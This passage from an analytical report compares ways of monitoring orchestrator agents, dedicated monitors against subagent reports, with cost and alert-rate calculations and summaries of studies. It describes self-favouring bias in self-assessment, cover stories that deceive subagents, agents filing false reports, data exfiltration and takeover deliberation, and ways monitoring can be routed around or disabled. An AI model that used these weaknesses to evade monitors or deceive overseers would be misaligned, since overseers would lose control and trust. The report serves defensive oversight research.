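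On programming tasks, models in a new conversation distinguished correct code from incorrect code almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they had just written the code themselves, AUROC fell to 0.92 if they rated it in the next turn and to 0.89 if they rated it in the same reply. The main change was that they rated incorrect code too highly. In another test, they were five times as likely to approve insecure code when the conversation presented it as their own.

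In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had made the disclosure itself. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce this bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code barely changed its ratings. The average usually stayed within half a point on the ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the code to the same model, another model or nobody. The bias depended mostly on whether the code appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier work. A dedicated monitor that reads the orchestrator's transcript in a new conversation should therefore avoid most of this bias, even if both run on the same model.

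An operator trying to save money could lose this protection by asking the orchestrator to assess its own run in a follow-up question. This is cheaper than having a new monitor read the transcript, because the computer can reuse earlier work, but it recreates the conditions in which Khullar and colleagues found the bias. Tests on prepared examples may not reveal it. On the programming tasks, AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the code presented as the monitor's own came from a different model.

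Most subagents would judge the orchestrator's task prompt as a message from someone else, so this bias should not make them lenient towards it. A fork in Claude Code might be an exception, since it begins with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation and could treat the orchestrator's actions as its own. Any subagent might also judge its own part in a harmful plan too leniently. In Case B, the subagent that moved the customers' keys would be a poor judge of whether moving them was safe. The operator could ask a new copy of the model that question, and ask the subagent only for facts, such as which files it had changed.

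Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks and had few examples of models taking seriously misaligned actions of their own accord, so the size of the bias in long runs is uncertain. Some evidence also suggests a favouritism that a new conversation would not remove. When Anthropic had five models judge the same simulated transcripts, it found slight signs that some judges favoured models from their own family. Running the monitor on another company's model would guard against this, if that model could read the transcripts well enough.

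## What each costs, and how they work together

No published experiment appears to have scored subagents' reports and a dedicated monitor on the same runs of a misaligned orchestrator. The nearest study, *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), concerns faults rather than deliberate misconduct. It had the agents in a failed session work out who had caused the failure, and compared their verdict with that of an outside evaluator running on the same model.

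### The nearest head-to-head test

The outside evaluator received the agents' standing instructions, all their messages and the user's request together. Each agent received only the section of the log it had participated in. It assessed its own work and the other agents' work in writing, then voted privately for what it thought was at fault, or voted that nothing was. A program added up the votes.

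The study used three sets of sessions. The first is 121 short cases from the Who&When benchmark, with two to four agents and failures that arose naturally. The researchers planted the faults in the other two sets, which are 150 trials with a simulated three-agent rehabilitation clinic and 102 with a simulated twelve-agent trading firm. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right culprits. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the agents' votes first and the outside evaluator second.

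| Sessions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 55% / 31% | 48% / 41% | 50% / 36% |
| Clinic | 63% / 17% | 47% / 32% | 31% / 13% |
| Trading firm | 85% / 54% | 83% / 33% | 67% / 40% |

The agents did better in all nine comparisons, and only the difference for GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When could easily have been chance. The evaluator often blamed the same trading analyst whatever the real fault was, perhaps because that analyst's data feed contained an obvious but harmless error. In the clinic, it rarely blamed the doctor, who comes first in the chain of decisions. It named the right culprits in three of the 180 trials in which the doctor was at fault, alone or with others. It tended to blame someone further down the chain or report no fault, which is worrying in a monitor that has to judge an orchestrator.

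Several features of the test favoured the agents. They used 5 to 23 times as many tokens as the evaluator, which attempted each case once. The program that counted their votes selected as many culprits as there were, while the evaluator's prompt, as described, did not include that number. The researchers also chose this voting method after comparing four.

The test also can't separate the effect of taking part in the work from the effect of reading a short log about it. Each voting agent was a language model given a role description and one agent's share of the record. An outside monitor assigned to each agent's log would have seen almost the same information, but the study didn't test that setup. The result may therefore support dividing the transcripts among several monitors as much as it supports upward monitoring.

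The agents knew that every session contained a fault, so they only had to identify the culprit, which is easier than noticing that there is one. The study gives no false-alarm rate. The planted fault most like misalignment was a trading researcher who appeared to argue for an investment while undermining the case for it. A fuller version of the protocol, in which the agents also questioned one another, identified this researcher in 3 of 51 runs, and the evaluator did barely better.

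### What the watching costs in tokens

Suppose the orchestrator's transcript contains 0.4 million tokens and each of the eight subagents' transcripts contains 0.3 million. Reading all nine once would then take 2.8 million tokens. These lengths, and the prices and rates used below, are illustrative.

At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, that is $0.80 or $5.60 per run. A company with 10,000 runs a day would pay $8,000 or $56,000 a day. Giving each transcript to a separate monitor costs no more than having one monitor read them all, because the total length is the same.

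Although subagents have already read the material, questioning one after it finishes makes the model process its whole context again. For eight subagents, this comes to 2.4 million tokens, nearly as much as an all-transcripts monitor reads. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has recently processed, the questions cost $0.48 per run instead of $4.80. The cheapest method is to have each subagent answer in the same turn as its final reply, which adds only a few hundred tokens per subagent.

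Looking for evidence takes more tokens and time than answering a question. If each subagent spends 5% more tokens on checking, the eight transcripts together grow by 120,000 tokens. The delay may matter more. Anthropic notes that in its Research system, one slow subagent can hold up the entire run when the orchestrator waits for a whole batch. If each of eight subagents independently has a 10% chance of stopping to investigate something, 57% of batches will be delayed.

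Nearly all of this cost falls on honest runs. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) tested two sets of monitoring instructions on teams of language-model agents, some of which included a disruptive member. The weaker instructions told agents to point out bottlenecks and question the teammate concerned. The stronger ones told them to name who was causing the problem and issue a correction. The stronger instructions helped when the source of the problem was hardest to find, and raised the score from 5.0 to 6.5 in teams where one member encroached on others' roles. They made coordination worse in teams with no disruptive member.

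### Alerts per day

Suppose ten of the company's 10,000 daily runs are harmful. As assumed earlier, each of eight independent subagents detects 25% of harmful runs, the monitor detects 80%, and each subagent and the monitor falsely flag 1% of harmless runs. If staff need 15 minutes to investigate an alert, the daily workload is as follows.

| What raises an alert | True alerts | False alerts | Hours of review |
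|---|---|---|---|
| Any subagent's report | 9 | 772 | 195 |
| Reports from two subagents | 6 | 27 | 8 |
| The dedicated monitor | 8 | 100 | 27 |

Acting on any single report would take about 24 people working full time and would catch one more harmful run a day than the monitor does. At $50 an hour, their time would cost about $9,800 a day, more than the tokens needed to read every orchestrator's transcript. Requiring two reports has the lowest staff cost of the three rules, but it misses four harmful runs a day.

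Large numbers of false alerts also make people worse at recognising true ones. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares agent monitoring with computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. It reports that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. Reviewing an agent's conduct can also require specialist knowledge, for instance to tell a defensible decision about a bank customer from a discriminatory one.

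Some signals that look alarming are too common to be useful for detection. In the takeover scenario that Zarov and colleagues ran, 88–98% of agents at each checkpoint considered in their reasoning whether to take control from the human committee, but none did. A monitor that flagged every such thought would have flagged nearly every agent.

### Putting the two together

An operator can arrange the watchers in series, so that a subagent's report only triggers a full reading by the monitor and staff see the run only if the monitor also flags it. If their errors are independent, the rates multiply:

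detection = 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%

false alarms = 7.7% × 1% ≈ 0.08%

Staff would receive about seven true alerts and eight false ones a day. The monitor would read 781 runs instead of 10,000. This would cost about $4,400 a day, plus the price of the subagents' reports, instead of $56,000.

In parallel, either watcher may raise the alarm, and a harmful run escapes only if both miss it:

detection = 1 − (0.10 × 0.20) = 98%

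false alarms = 1 − (0.923 × 0.99) ≈ 8.6%

That flags almost all of the ten harmful runs, along with 864 harmless ones. A monitor alone might catch as many harmful runs if the operator lowered its threshold until it flagged 8.6% of harmless runs.

The operator can improve the series arrangement by making the monitor more sensitive for the runs the subagents refer to it. About one in 87 of those runs is harmful, compared with one in 1,000 of all runs, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable at this stage. If the monitor could detect 95% of harmful runs at a 10% false-alarm rate, the two stages together would detect about 85% with 0.77% false alarms. On these assumptions, the combination would do better than the monitor alone, which detects 80% with 1% false alarms.

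Shared errors shrink these gains. In the middle column of the next table, a cover story deceives all eight subagents in 60% of harmful runs, as in the earlier example, but the monitor's errors remain independent of theirs. In the last column, the monitor flags a run only if a subagent also reports it, which is the greatest overlap these rates allow. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

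| Arrangement | Independent errors | Cover story deceives the subagents | Greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series: a report triggers a full reading | 72% / 0.08% | 32% / 0.08% | 80% / 1% |
| Parallel: either raises the alarm | 98% / 8.6% | 88% / 8.6% | 90% / 7.7% |

The cover story cuts the series arrangement's detection rate by more than half, because the monitor never reads the runs that the subagents don't flag. The parallel arrangement's detection rate is still eight percentage points higher than the monitor's alone, but it catches less than one extra harmful run a day and raises 764 extra false alerts. At the greatest overlap, the series arrangement performs exactly like the monitor and the parallel one like the subagents, so combining them doesn't improve detection. The series arrangement may still save money, since the monitor reads fewer runs.

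The two invented cases show a larger risk in the series arrangement. If the subagents in Case B have no useful evidence and each reports 1% of runs, harmful or not, only 7.7% of the harmful runs would reach the monitor. The two stages together would then catch about 6% of harmful runs, although the monitor would catch 80% if it read every run. In parallel, they would catch 82%.

In the version of Case A where the reply omits the failures, the testing subagent may well file a report, but the second reading has to include the subagent's transcript. A monitor that saw only the orchestrator's transcript would flag 1% of these runs by chance, so it would reject 99% of the correct reports.

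A light check could also serve as the first stage, in place of subagents. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its "constitutional classifiers", which look for policy violations in a model's outputs, from 23% to about 1%. A light check runs on all traffic, and a heavier analysis runs only on the small share that the check flags. An operator could similarly read every orchestrator's transcript, then read the subagents' transcripts only in the 108 runs flagged each day, for about $8,600. This would suit Case B but fail in the version of Case A where the orchestrator's transcript contains no evidence of the failures.

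### Subagents as witnesses

All these arrangements ask subagents to judge whether a run looks harmful, but subagents often see too little of the run to tell. An operator can instead ask them to report what they observed and leave the judgment to someone who sees more of the run.

The simplest design is a reporting channel that bypasses the orchestrator. This channel would help in Case A if the testing subagent used it to send the number of failures and its evidence. It does little for Case B, where each subagent's task looks ordinary.

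How well a reporting channel works may depend mainly on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents alongside a peer that cheated and counted how many mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Two Claude models mentioned it in 87–97% of reports, and the other models in 0–20%. Telling agents to expect an auditor made little difference; 31% of them reported the peer, compared with 29% of agents who weren't told. The agents were reporting an equal rather than a superior, but the gap between models is wide enough that operators should test their own subagents before relying on them.

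The operator should also avoid penalising an orchestrator based on a report alone. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated groups of competing agents, half good and half bad, that could report each other for breaking rules. When every report immediately removed its target, bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, and in two of the three environments good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. Some of these bad agents had only been trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, and nobody had suggested that they abuse the reports.

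Ye and Steinhardt got better results by keeping a reliability score for each agent and increasing the penalty for repeated false reports. Their best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the original while removing the same share of bad agents. Subagents working on one job have less reason to harm each other than the competing agents in that study had. They also usually stop running before they can build up a record, so an operator would have to keep a score for each role or model rather than for each subagent.

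In a second design, the monitor reads the orchestrator's transcript and then questions particular subagents. In Case A it would notice that the orchestrator claimed a pass without having seen the results, and ask the testing subagent how many tests had failed. This would use at most 0.7 million tokens, a quarter of the tokens needed to read everything, and the monitor would not depend on the subagent deciding to speak up. In Case B the questions would add little unless a subagent could find out who owns the new server address.

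Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results suggest questioning subagents separately. When their trading agents read one another's assessments before voting, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the three models. Most of the assessments mentioned the harmless error in the data feed, so agents voted for the analyst responsible for it as well as the real culprit. The researchers say the agents had switched from answering what caused the failure to answering what looked odd in the session.

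Letting the agents question each other recovered only part of the loss in the trading sessions with those two models, and it reduced accuracy further in the clinic. It was by far the most expensive step, because every exchange resent an agent's full context. In the trading sessions, it raised the total cost to 78–111 times the outside evaluator's. A monitor that asks each subagent one question avoids the crowd effect and most of that expense.

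*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a method that could help operators measure whether agents answer honestly. It gives models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour, and an outside judge reads the whole session to decide when a report was warranted. But because the judge decides which cases count, an agent gets no credit for revealing something the judge missed. A test of subagents as witnesses would need to plant the misconduct, so that the researchers knew the truth without relying on the subagents or the monitor.

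The third design checks the orchestrator's claims against the subagents' records without asking anyone. This catches the lie in every version of Case A, as long as the log of the test run is complete, and a short program could do the comparison with very little compute. Anthropic already grades its Research system on whether claims match their sources, among other criteria. It tried using several judges for different criteria, but a single model call that returned scores and a pass or fail grade was the most consistent and agreed best with human judgement.

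Checking claims does not help in Case B if the orchestrator's final report is true. The report could accurately list the changes to the settings file, the crash reporter and the server addresses. To catch the scheme, the operator would also have to check the addresses in the task prompts.

Pramod and colleagues consider the orchestrator's transcript the natural place to look for a harmful job divided among subagents, but they point out that a monitor can see only what its operator controls. If another company runs some of the subagents, the monitor can't see their work, and questioning them may be the only way to learn what they saw. If another company runs the orchestrator, the monitor can't see its transcript, and the subagents' task prompts might be the only available record of Case B's plan. Collecting those prompts in one place would then be far more useful than asking each subagent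 for its opinion.

### What developers have published

AI companies monitor their internal agents mainly with dedicated monitors. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two arrangements in use at different laboratories. In one, a single monitor covers almost all internal coding work. In the other, one monitor reads only what the model wrote, a second also reads the text the model received, and riskier kinds of traffic get more attention. A later stage filters out most of the initial alerts and summarises the rest. The monitor is a frontier model, so it may not qualify as trusted, and the laboratories recognise the risk that it could collude with the agents it watches.

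A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report reading it for the cybers* (2026), gives figures for Anthropic's monitoring. One monitor reads the output of every model call that uses extended reasoning in common agent software. Another reads both input and output for 25% of the consequential tool calls by common coding agents, but for only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involves tools. About half of the text processed in agent software eventually reaches this second monitor. After filtering, about 50 runs a week go to human researchers. The monitoring does not cover all agent use, and there are simple ways to disable it.

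A monitor that reads only outputs would see the false claim in Case A but not the subagent's reply that contradicts it. Sampling misses less than the percentages suggest, because each sampled call includes the conversation up to that point. If an orchestrator made ten consequential calls, a monitor that sampled a quarter of them at random would read at least one in 94% of runs. It might still miss a task assigned after the last call it sampled.

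An earlier Anthropic risk report also lists monitoring of proposed code changes, security monitoring, and what staff notice when using the models normally. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*, Google DeepMind has used a million tasks to test a prototype that reviews coding agents' work after they have done it. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google as expecting that containing and overseeing its agents will take "increasingly costly measures".

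Outsiders can't yet judge how much of the companies' internal agent activity is monitored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, says developers do not disclose this share. It also says OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the evaluations involved in the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI's account only implied. A monitor that catches 80% of the harmful runs it checks, but checks only half of all runs, catches 40% of harmful runs overall if they are equally common in the other half. Evaluators inside the companies could check coverage directly and test whether agents can route their work around the monitor.

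None of these accounts gives the full cost of monitoring internal agents, and no developer appears to have published results for a channel through which subagents report on their orchestrator. A company that already stores every transcript could test both methods fairly cheaply. It would plant misconduct in some runs, match each with a harmless version, and record the monitor's scores and the subagents' reports on the same runs, along with the tokens and staff time each method used.
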